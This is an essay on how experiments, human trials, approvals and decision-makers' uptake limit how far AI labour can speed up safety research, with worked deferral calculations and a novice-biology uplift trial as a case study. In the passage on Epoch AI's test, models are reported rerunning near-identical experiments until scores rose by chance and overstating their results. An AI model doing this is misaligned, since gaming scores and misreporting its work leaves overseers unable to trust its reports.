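# Serial time, human studies and human uptake as limits on AI-accelerated research

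## Why AI labour speeds up some research more than the rest

In AI-compressed research, AI labour does in months what would have taken people years. Expecting it affects planning in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. If researchers will soon have much stronger AI help, the field can leave some questions until then, which is called deferral, and use today's people and money elsewhere.

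Deferring research works badly when it is slow for reasons other than a shortage of labour. A study that follows children through five years of school takes five years, however many AI systems are available to analyse the data. Extra labour does not make cells grow faster either, and a ministry may need a year to consider a finding and change a rule. For each safety question, a planner therefore has to ask how much of the work AI labour can shorten and whether the rest will fit into the time that remains.

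### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological development in less than a decade, and they think this may be an understatement. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who could make an equal contribution, and estimate that it would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total. This estimate multiplies two trends. Each year, the same computing power runs about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Once AI research effort rivals human effort, the total grows at close to the AI rate, and technology advances faster. The estimate assumes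 that the trends of early 2025 hold until AI reaches parity.

To convey the pace, they imagine the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

Faster technological progress would not simply make the same events happen sooner, because people would not think, learn or talk to each other any faster, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances as much as it really did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have about a tenth of their usual time to work out what a new weapon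 or medicine does and decide how to respond. AI advisers might help a good deal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect the speed of human thought and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions.

Fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, would speed up most. High-energy physics and drug development would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave the example of a trial of how eating fat rather than protein affects life expectancy. An ideal trial would take 70 years, because it would have to relate what people ate early in life to when they died.

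### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes thinking about this unevenness using the economic concept of marginal returns, the extra output that one more unit of an input brings. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what timescale. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), published the same month, quotes this passage.

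Amodei lists five factors that can limit progress when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at a set pace, and so does communication with people. Many experiments must also be done in sequence because each builds on the last, so a project as large as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. The second factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

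The third factor is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies under gravity only marginally further ahead than people can now. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says that nuclear power and supersonic flight worked, but that regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced their impact. The last factor is physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

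Some of these factors matter more than others in deciding when to start research. Chaos and physical law mostly limit what anyone can find out or build at any date, so they seldom give a reason to start early. Slow processes in the outside world, missing data and human constraints all cause delays, which a researcher can begin to work through now.

Amodei expects the other factors to constrain AI heavily at first, but thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them, except for physical laws. AI might, for example, develop a laboratory method that replaces live-animal experiments, or help reform the clinical trial system. In biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Many of them do not depend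 on each other, so a large AI workforce could pursue them in parallel. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a hundred years of progress into one, because experiments take time and some have to be repeated.

Amodei is more hopeful about clinical trials than MacAskill and Moorhouse. He attributes much of the trials' slowness to having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. The two positions are closer than they look, because a delay of about a year per drug barely changes a forecast for the coming decade but is too long for anyone who needs the answer in six months.

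*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay about risks, repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI as, roughly, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. His forecast of 5 to 10 years counts from the arrival of such a system, so its starting point has not changed. But repeating the definition does not reaffirm the list of limits or the forecast, and both are best read as his views in 2024.

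### Terms for the delays

Amodei's factors explain why delays arise. For planning it helps to sort the time itself:

- Compressible labour is the part of a project's duration that AI labour can shorten, such as design, coding, analysis and writing.
- Fixed time is the part that more or faster research labour does not shorten. The five years of the school study are fixed time.
- Serial time is calendar time that passes because each step depends on the result of the one before. Ten month-long experiments take one month side by side, and ten months if each design has to wait for the previous result.
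- Uptake time runs from a finished result to a decision that uses it. In 2020 almost a month went by between the announcement of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine trial results and the US regulator's key meeting on emergency authorisation, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note.
- The deferral window is the time between the arrival of strong AI research help and the date by which someone needs an answer.

Serial time and fixed time overlap but differ. Each step in a chain of mathematical lemmas consists of thinking, so a faster thinker finishes sooner, although a thousand extra thinkers may not help at all. In a chain of month-long experiments, neither faster thinking nor more thinkers would help much.

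The deferral window runs from the arrival of strong AI help to the date a decision is due, and both dates are uncertain. If strong help arrives in 2028 and a regulator must decide in 2030, the window is two years. A study with a three-year follow-up would not fit, even if AI did all the design and analysis instantly.

### The case for deferral and where it fails

Work done by hand loses most of its value if a machine can do it soon afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue against deferring everything, accept this and give drug discovery as an example. If AI is about to accelerate drug discovery dramatically, extra investment in searching for candidate drugs by hand pays off only in the short period before the AI arrives. After that, the AI's output far exceeds whatever the earlier search found. The same is true of any safety question that can be answered mainly through labour that AI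 can compress into much less time. A team that spends two years on an analysis that a later system could do in an afternoon loses two years it could have spent on other work.

Some people take the argument much further and say that only alignment needs work today. They argue that if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other problem will matter. They expect that an aligned AI could solve the other problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the conclusion for a few topics. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences, which they expect to come late in the period of rapid change, though they would still like a few people to build up expertise.

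The drug example covers only the search for candidates. A candidate still has to go through human trials and regulatory review, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this stage could become a major bottleneck even if AI invented thousands of excellent drugs. One project can therefore contain a stage worth deferring and another worth starting early, so a single decision about drug development as a whole would be wrong for one of them.

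Leaving a problem for later AI to solve also fails if the problem arrives before AI that can solve it. AI that can disrupt public reasoning may come before AI that can govern such disruption. A group could also use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the stronger systems that came later.

The chance to deal with a problem sometimes ends before the problem arrives. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could shape how many drones they build years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but only while neither knows who will win. Researchers can likewise lose the chance to take a baseline, which is a measurement of people or institutions before, or without,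 exposure to the AI being studied.

Another reason to begin early is that treaties, new institutions and training people can all take years. Some early work also makes later help from AI more useful. Collecting good data in a field, or turning a vague worry into a well-defined question, could let AI contribute months sooner, which matters a lot when progress is very fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about help from aligned superintelligence. A safety researcher deciding in 2026 what to postpone may be counting on weaker AI. Weaker AI arrives sooner, which lengthens the deferral window, but it can take over less of the work.

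### AI research ability in late 2026

By November 2026 AI was strong at research tasks with checkable answers and much less reliable where the work called for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that public models are rapidly improving at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the November update finds some abilities still growing exponentially. The growth rate is more certain than the length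 of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes, which is harder to do where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Slow feedback may therefore both delay research and make it harder to train AI to do that kind of research.

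*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of complete research projects by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that rivalled one human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. At comparable running times, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until their scores improved by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had evidently memorised it. Owen and Bye still stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

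Benchmarks may also overstate how well models perform in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected task length is 33 times the length OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times the length Google observes.

Even so, AI is already speeding up the development of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models have been improving at about twice the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says AI is probably responsible for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found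 most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that that doubling took about ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms account for the whole acceleration, researchers must be finding improvements more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to rise with the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the labour needed further. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

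On these figures, ten times the labour produces twice the progress in a field whose experiments run on computers and don't require following patients or growing cells. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this doubling as evidence against the economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent any large gain from extra labour. Davidson thinks the shortage could still limit gains later, as labour keeps growing faster than the supply of chips for experiments.

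## How to calculate whether a question can wait

Anthropic's doubled pace of progress is an average across all of the company's research. For a single question, a planner can be more exact by listing the steps of the project that would answer it and working out which ones AI could shorten. The calculation needs only arithmetic, though several of the inputs are guesses.

### Finding the longest chain of steps

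For each step, the planner writes down how long it takes today, which steps have to finish before it can begin, and whether the time is spent on research labour or waiting. Steps that involve both need to be split. Recruiting volunteers, for example, splits into writing an advertisement, which is labour, and waiting weeks for enough people to reply.

The table sets out an invented human uplift study, which measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do.

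| Step | Has to follow | Kind of time | Weeks today | Weeks if labour is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the study | nothing | labour | 10 | 1 |
| Build the test software | design | labour | 14 | 1.4 |
| Get ethics approval | design | waiting | 12 | 12 |
| Run sessions with participants | software and approval | waiting | 20 | 20 |
| Analyse the data | sessions | labour | 10 | 1 |
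| Write the report | analysis | labour | 6 | 0.6 |

The steps add up to 72 weeks, but the project takes 60, because the team builds the software while the ethics committee considers the application. A project lasts as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which here consists of design, software, sessions, analysis and writing. Project managers call this chain the critical path. Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of Remington Rand developed a method for finding it in the late 1950s. The ethics approval is not on the critical path, so the committee could take two weeks longer without delaying the project.

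The planner then divides the time on the longest chain into fixed time, F, which is the 20 weeks of sessions, and compressible labour, C, which is the other 40 weeks. Uptake time, U, begins when the report is finished, and the people who will use the result are the best people to ask how long it will last.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time the computer spends on that part. The same arithmetic works for research. Let f be the fraction of a project's time that AI does not speed up, and suppose the rest runs s times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes f for the unchanged part and (1 − f)/s for the rest, so

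overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

In the uplift study, 20 of the 60 weeks are fixed, so f is one third. If the other 40 weeks, which are labour, go ten times faster, they take 4 weeks. The project then takes 24 weeks, 2.5 times faster than before. It can never be more than 3 times faster, because the 20 weeks of sessions remain even if the labour takes no time. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in the speed of labour. Doubling the speed saves 20 weeks, and going from twice to ten times as fast saves another 16, but going from ten to a hundred times as fast saves less than 4.

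*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this limit to whole fields of science. Duraisamy guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would cap the speed-up at tenfold however good the AI became. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because enough intelligence might change the proportions.

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers an extreme case, a room from a Japanese cartoon where a year passes for every day outside. If Google shut its Android programmers in the room, they would come out the next day with a year's worth of new code, but Google would still have to test the features in real conditions, review them and get them to customers. Gwern thinks that minds running on computers would do better than people in the room, partly because they could work on something else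 while they waited. Doing other work would not make the result they were waiting for arrive any sooner.

The figure of 24 weeks for the uplift study is right only if the ethics approval never holds up the project. It doesn't today, because the committee takes 12 weeks and the software takes 14 to build. Once the software takes only 1.4 weeks, the team has to wait for the committee. The longest chain then runs through the approval and lasts 34.6 weeks, so the project is only 1.7 times faster than it is today. The planner therefore has to look for the longest chain again after shortening the labour, because it may include a delay that doesn't hold up the project now.

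### The deferral test

A question can wait if the whole project, including uptake, fits inside the deferral window, W:

F + C/s + U ≤ W

Suppose strong AI help arrives 12 months before a decision is due. AI makes labour ten times faster, so a project that needs 12 months of labour at today's speed would need 1.2. Decision-makers then need 6 months to absorb the result and act on it. If the study also has 3 months of fixed time, which AI can't shorten, the total is 3 + 1.2 + 6 = 10.2 months, and the question can wait for AI help. If the study has to follow people for 24 months, the total is 24 + 1.2 + 6 = 31.2 months, which is too long to wait.

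The planner can save effort by starting with the parts that AI doesn't shorten. In the longer study, F and U alone take 30 months, so the study wouldn't fit in the available time at any value of s. In the shorter study, F and U leave 3 months for 12 months of labour, so s has to be at least 4. The planner doesn't need a more precise estimate of s than whether it will reach that threshold.

The longer study misses the deadline by 19.2 months, so to finish on time it has to start more than 19.2 months before the AI arrives. The extra time is needed because the 19.2-month gap was calculated as if AI sped up all the labour, but a team that starts before the AI arrives has to set up the study at today's speed.

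Suppose 8 of the 12 months of labour go on design, software and recruitment, and the other 4 on analysis after the follow-up ends. The start date comes from counting back from the deadline:

- The decision is due 12 months after the AI arrives, and uptake takes 6 months, so the team has to finish its report by month 6.
- Analysis with AI help takes 0.4 months, so the follow-up has to end by month 5.6.
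- The follow-up lasts 24 months, so it has to begin 18.4 months before the AI arrives.
- Setting it up takes 8 months, so work has to start 26.4 months before the AI arrives.

The team has to start more than seven months earlier than one would expect from the shortfall. This gap grows with the share of labour that comes before the waiting begins. If all 12 months of labour were set-up, the team would have to start 30 months ahead.

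Even when a question fails the test, people can leave some of the work to the AI. The team in this example can still leave it the 4 months of analysis, but has to do the set-up early so that the follow-up can begin.

### When AI help arrives gradually

The test treats strong AI help as arriving on a particular day, but in practice models improve month by month. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a light-hearted 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, deals with the same problem for computers. It starts from Moore's law, by which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone with a very long calculation may therefore finish sooner by waiting a while and then buying a faster machine.

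If a job would take N months on today's machine and its owner waits w months before buying, it finishes after

w + N × 2^(−w/18) months

Waiting makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The best plan is to wait until a new machine could do the job in 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. Any job that takes less than 26 months today should therefore start at once. A job that takes 41 months today should wait a year, and it then finishes 38 months from now instead of 41.

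To use the formula for AI help, a planner replaces the 18 months with the time research labour takes to double in speed. If that is a year, the threshold falls from 26 months to 17, and if it is six months, the threshold is just under 9. Only labour that AI can speed up counts towards N. Fixed time takes just as long whenever it starts, so waiting a month delays its end by a month. A five-year study that contains 12 months of such labour therefore counts as a 12-month job, and if labour speed doubles yearly, it should start now because 12 months is below the 17-month threshold.

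Researchers can also switch to a better model partway through a project, whereas the computer buyer is stuck with one machine until the job is done. If labour speed doubles every year, a team that begins a 12-month job today and upgrades continuously finishes in about 9 months. If the same team waits a year, it needs only 5 months of work but finishes 17 months from today. Waiting saves 4 months of work but delays the answer by 8 months. When AI help improves gradually and researchers can adopt it as they go, waiting does not let them finish sooner, so the reason to wait is to free their time and money for something else.

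When faster labour arrives gradually, the deferral window also has no clear beginning, so the planner can look for the latest safe start instead. Suppose a decision is due 24 months from now, the study has 3 months of fixed time after the labour, and uptake takes 6 months. The labour has to end by month 15. If labour speed doubles yearly, work that would take 12 months at today's speed can be done in the 6 months before that deadline, so the team can wait until about month 9 to start.

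### Allowing for uncertainty

All of these inputs are uncertain, and s is especially hard to measure. The ideal evidence would compare researchers' productivity with and without AI, but METR (2026) warns that it is very difficult to run an experiment that estimates the effect accurately. It is also easy to mistake the increase in labour for s. Cotra estimated that about ten times the labour had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. Setting s to 10 on that basis would assume that a tenfold workforce finishes each task in a tenth of the time. If labour steps ran only twice as fast, the study with 3 months of fixed time would take 15 months and miss its 12-month window.

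The length of the window can also depend on the speed of AI. Some decisions are due on a calendar date, such as a vote or the end of a consultation, while others are due when AI reaches a certain ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon. If AI progresses twice as fast as the planner expected, a 12-month window of the second kind shrinks to 6 months, but participants and committees take as long as before. Faster AI can therefore make deferral less safe, even though it speeds up the labour.

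Forecasts of when strong help will arrive differ by decades. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that planners should work with the whole range of credible dates rather than pick one. He considers waiting for the uncertainty to clear up a poor choice, because the answer will probably come only when it is too late for anything but a hurried response. Applying this to the deferral test means trying several windows. For example, if a planner gives a 40% chance to a window of 6 months and a 60% chance to one of a year or more, the study that needs 10.2 months would be in time with probability 0.6.

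That probability can go into a comparison of costs and benefits. The figures here are invented.

| | Start now | Wait for AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0M | $1.2M |
| Chance that the answer is in time | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chance that an answer in time is useful | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a useful answer in time | 0.7 | 0.54 |

If a useful answer is worth V, the expected value is 0.7V − $2.0M for starting now and 0.54V − $1.2M for waiting. Starting now costs $0.8M more and adds 0.16 to the chance of success, so it is the better choice if V is more than $5M. If V is below about $2.2M, neither option is worth its cost.

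If the chance of being in time rises from 0.6 to 0.9, waiting produces a useful answer with probability 0.81. Waiting is then both cheaper and more likely to succeed than starting now, so it is the better choice however much the answer is worth. The minimum chance of being in time that justifies waiting rises with the value of the answer, from 69% at $10M to 73% at $20M. It never exceeds 78%, because above that point waiting is more likely than starting now to give a useful answer, and it is also cheaper.

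The comparison assumes that a team that waits spends its $1.2M even if the answer comes too late. If the team could foresee that it would miss the deadline and cancel, waiting would cost $0.72M on average, and starting now would be better only above $8M.

### Why later work may be more useful

In the illustration, an answer that arrives in time is useful with probability 0.9 if the team waits and 0.7 if it starts now. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord described the reason for such a gap, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. His example is someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific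 research done early would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Ord also named kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction and changing it, which saves more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities, for example through training or a better-run organisation, and people can use these for longer if they gain them early. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by raising money or bringing people into a field. An hour of early movement-building might produce a hundred hours of later work, and Ord thought it plausible that labour spent on growth or a better direction was worth ten times as much early as late. Ord added serial depth, the need to complete some work in stages, with less confidence.

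Ord was writing when surveyed experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. With less time left, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, since the future systems look more like the ones researchers can already study. Growth also has less time to compound. For example, a programme that takes four years to train a researcher would do little to inform a decision due in three years.

In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob make a more recent argument for waiting. Their subject is AI strategy, the study of how the arrival of advanced AI may go and what to do about it. They argue that AI will at some point expand the capacity for this research so much that work done today may be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before then. They suggest assuming that a question about the later stages of AI's arrival can wait unless there is a particular reason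 to study it now. For concreteness, they end the early period a month or two after research capacity has grown a hundredfold, to give the new capacity time to produce something.

A month or two may well be enough for strategy research, which consists almost entirely of thinking, so F in the deferral test is close to zero. It would not be enough for a study with a two-year follow-up.

Even for strategy, Ord thinks the argument should affect how much people work on a topic but not rule it out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that AI will add almost nothing. Work done now is then worth about half what it would be without AI help. The best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best on another, so a planner might still choose the topic despite this discount. If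 the chance of that much AI help is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth.

Ord doubts that anyone can often be more than 90% sure that AI will overtake work on a topic. The researchers who need the best AI tools may not have access to them. People may need the analysis earlier than expected, because ideas take time to spread. AI may also become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. If the value of each extra unit of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done, Ord calculates that a topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much effort as an equally important topic with no such chance. A topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

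Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob also recommend a small first attempt at many of the questions that people postpone, in case postponing them was a mistake. For an empirical study, spending money early can also keep open the option of doing the study later. Suppose that in the illustration, spending $0.4M now on design and approvals would raise the chance of being in time from 0.6 to 0.85, and the remaining $1.2M would be spent after the AI arrives. The chance of a useful answer in time would be 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, for $1.6M. This is better than starting the whole project now, which costs more and is less likely to succeed. It is also better than simply waiting if a useful answer is worth more than about $1.8M.

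### Better reasoning and fewer experiments

The calculations so far treat F as given. But researchers choose how many experiments to run, partly by comparing the resources needed for another experiment with those needed for more thought. If thought comes to require very few resources, they may run fewer experiments.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for the 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this reply. It accepts the arithmetic of Amdahl's law. If a shopping trip takes two hours of riding a horse there and back and one hour of choosing groceries, a car ten times faster than the horse only cuts the total from 3 hours to 1.2. This happens to be the same 2.5-fold gain as in the uplift study.

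A good enough reasoner can also reduce the waiting. It may notice that old data already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one and separate the results afterwards. It can design equipment that runs experiments faster. Sometimes it can skip the test by building something that will work whatever the answer is.

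People already think for longer when experiments are expensive. Software engineers experiment constantly because a change costs little. Space probes are expensive, so their designers plan for much longer and fit as many experiments as possible onto each one. Einstein's general relativity was not tested on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Careful physicists arguably had enough evidence to accept it without the eclipse.

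The site's other historical example, the Human Genome Project, is weaker evidence about time. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and its researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods. But the plan was for 15 years, so even a well-funded project that kept working to remove its bottlenecks took 13.

How much the argument helps depends on what F consists of. Suppose the 24 months in the deferral test are eight 3-month rounds of experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. After labour and uptake, the 12-month window leaves 4.8 months for experiments. Four rounds would reduce F to 12 months and the total to 19.2, which is still too long. Two rounds would bring the total to 13.2 months, still slightly too long. If the AI can plan well enough to put everything into a single round, F falls to 3 months, the total is 10.2,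 and the question can wait. The extra planning adds little time, since even doubling the labour to 24 months at today's speed would bring the total to only 11.4 months.

If the 24 months are one continuous follow-up of the same people, there are no rounds to remove. Getting an answer sooner would require accepting a different kind of evidence, and every method for doing that involves a trade-off.

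The argument is also about reasoners far better than people, and these may arrive later than the help a planner is counting on. The models in Epoch AI's test kept rerunning near-identical experiments. Until AI systems show that they can choose experiments well, it is safer to run the deferral test with today's number of rounds and assign a separate probability to any reduction.

### Common errors

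Institutions can choose to shorten bureaucratic delays, unlike the time a cell takes to grow, but planners often treat both as physical. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes how long scientists wait for legal agreements between universities, permission to use protected genomic data, visas and peer review. More research labour does not shorten these waits, so they belong in F. In the uplift study, an ethics committee that answered within nine days instead of 12 weeks would save more than ten weeks once AI had shortened the labour. It helps to list the two kinds of waiting separately, and to assume a faster committee decision only if the committee has agreed to it.

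Leaving out uptake makes many projects look safer to postpone than they are. A study with 6 months of fixed time and 1.2 months of labour takes 7.2 months, which fits within a 12-month window. Adding 6 months for uptake brings the total to 13.2 months, too late to inform the decision.

Some planners measure the window from today instead of from the arrival of strong AI help, which makes it look longer than it is. Adding up every step would overstate the length of the uplift study by 12 weeks, and could lead a team to rush into work that could have waited.

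A single figure for F also doesn't account for a study that goes wrong. The 10.2-month project has 1.8 months to spare. If too few people turn up and the team has to repeat its 3 months of data collection, the project takes 13.2 months and misses the deadline. A planner who expects even one failed attempt should therefore start before the AI arrives.

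## Where the time goes in studies with human participants

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting basic molecular biology tasks, half of them with help from AI. Active Site, a research nonprofit, wanted to know whether AI models that beat experts on written biology tests would also help novices in the laboratory. Its human uplift study was a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

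Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A very large benefit from the mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

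The study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9M, according to a co-author's account for METR. The laboratory sessions took up only eight weeks of that.

### From design to analysis

Designing a trial means choosing the outcome, writing the tasks and their pass marks, and deciding on the statistical analysis in advance. AI can shorten most of this desk work, although models in late 2026 were still poor at designing evaluations.

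Piloting is slower because someone has to attempt the tasks. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%, but even these estimates were far too high. On the second day, the team had to add an easier pass mark because too few people were getting beyond the warm-up task. A larger pilot might have given better estimates, but a pilot that takes novices through every task lasts as long as the trial, and the team can't finish the trial's design until the pilot ends. The two rounds would take 16 weeks, one after the other.

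An institutional review board, which protects research participants, and a biosafety committee then had to approve the work. The review board also had to approve every later amendment. AI can draft an application quickly, but the committee members still have to read it and decide.

The team advertised for participants at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. Recruits had to be free for a four-hour session every weekday of the study and have at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. AI can screen the replies, but it can't make suitable people answer sooner. The team assigned all 153 participants to groups in a single batch, so the first recruits had to wait for the last. The season probably mattered too, because four in five participants were undergraduates, who tend to have free weekdays in summer. A similar team that isn't ready by June might have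 to wait a year.

In the exposure stage, each participant worked with or without the AI for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. AI labour does not shorten these hours, though spending more money might fit them into fewer weeks. The team ran morning and afternoon shifts because laboratory space was limited. With twice the space, each person could have worked eight hours a day and finished in four weeks. But the cells would not have grown any faster, and some procedures took several days, so participants would have had time for fewer attempts.

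Many human studies also have a follow-up stage, when researchers wait and measure people again. In this trial, researchers took the last measurements on the final day of sessions, so the results don't show whether participants kept the skills they had gained.

The sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Much of the work in those six months was work that AI does well, such as cleaning data, fitting statistical models, reading chat logs and writing. If all of the work had been of this kind and had gone ten times faster, the paper could have come out in September 2025. An advisory board also had to authorise publication, which means waiting for people rather than doing work.

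Some labour in a trial is physical, and today's AI does little to speed it up. At Active Site, two coordinators carried samples to the assessors so that the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from, and safety officers monitored the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern across science, citing a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The account for METR names skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, as the main barrier to more trials. Cost is a smaller barrier, since Active Site's trial cost about as much as some written biology tests for AI, which range from an estimated $0.4M to $2.9M.

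The gain from AI depends on how much of the year outside the sessions was desk work. Suppose the project took 52 weeks, 8 of them for sessions. If the other 44 weeks were all desk work and went ten times faster, the project would take 12.4 weeks, about a quarter as long. If 16 of those 44 weeks were spent on pilots, approvals, recruitment and other waiting, and only the remaining 28 went ten times faster, it would take 26.8 weeks, about half as long.

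Even the shorter of these times is too long for some decisions. According to the account for METR, AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Eight weeks of sessions can't fit into that gap, however fast the rest of the study goes. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants received two of them partway through.

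### How many people a study needs

Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The trial therefore had little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

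A planner can work out in advance how many people a study needs. Let p₁ be the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm when AI makes no difference,

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

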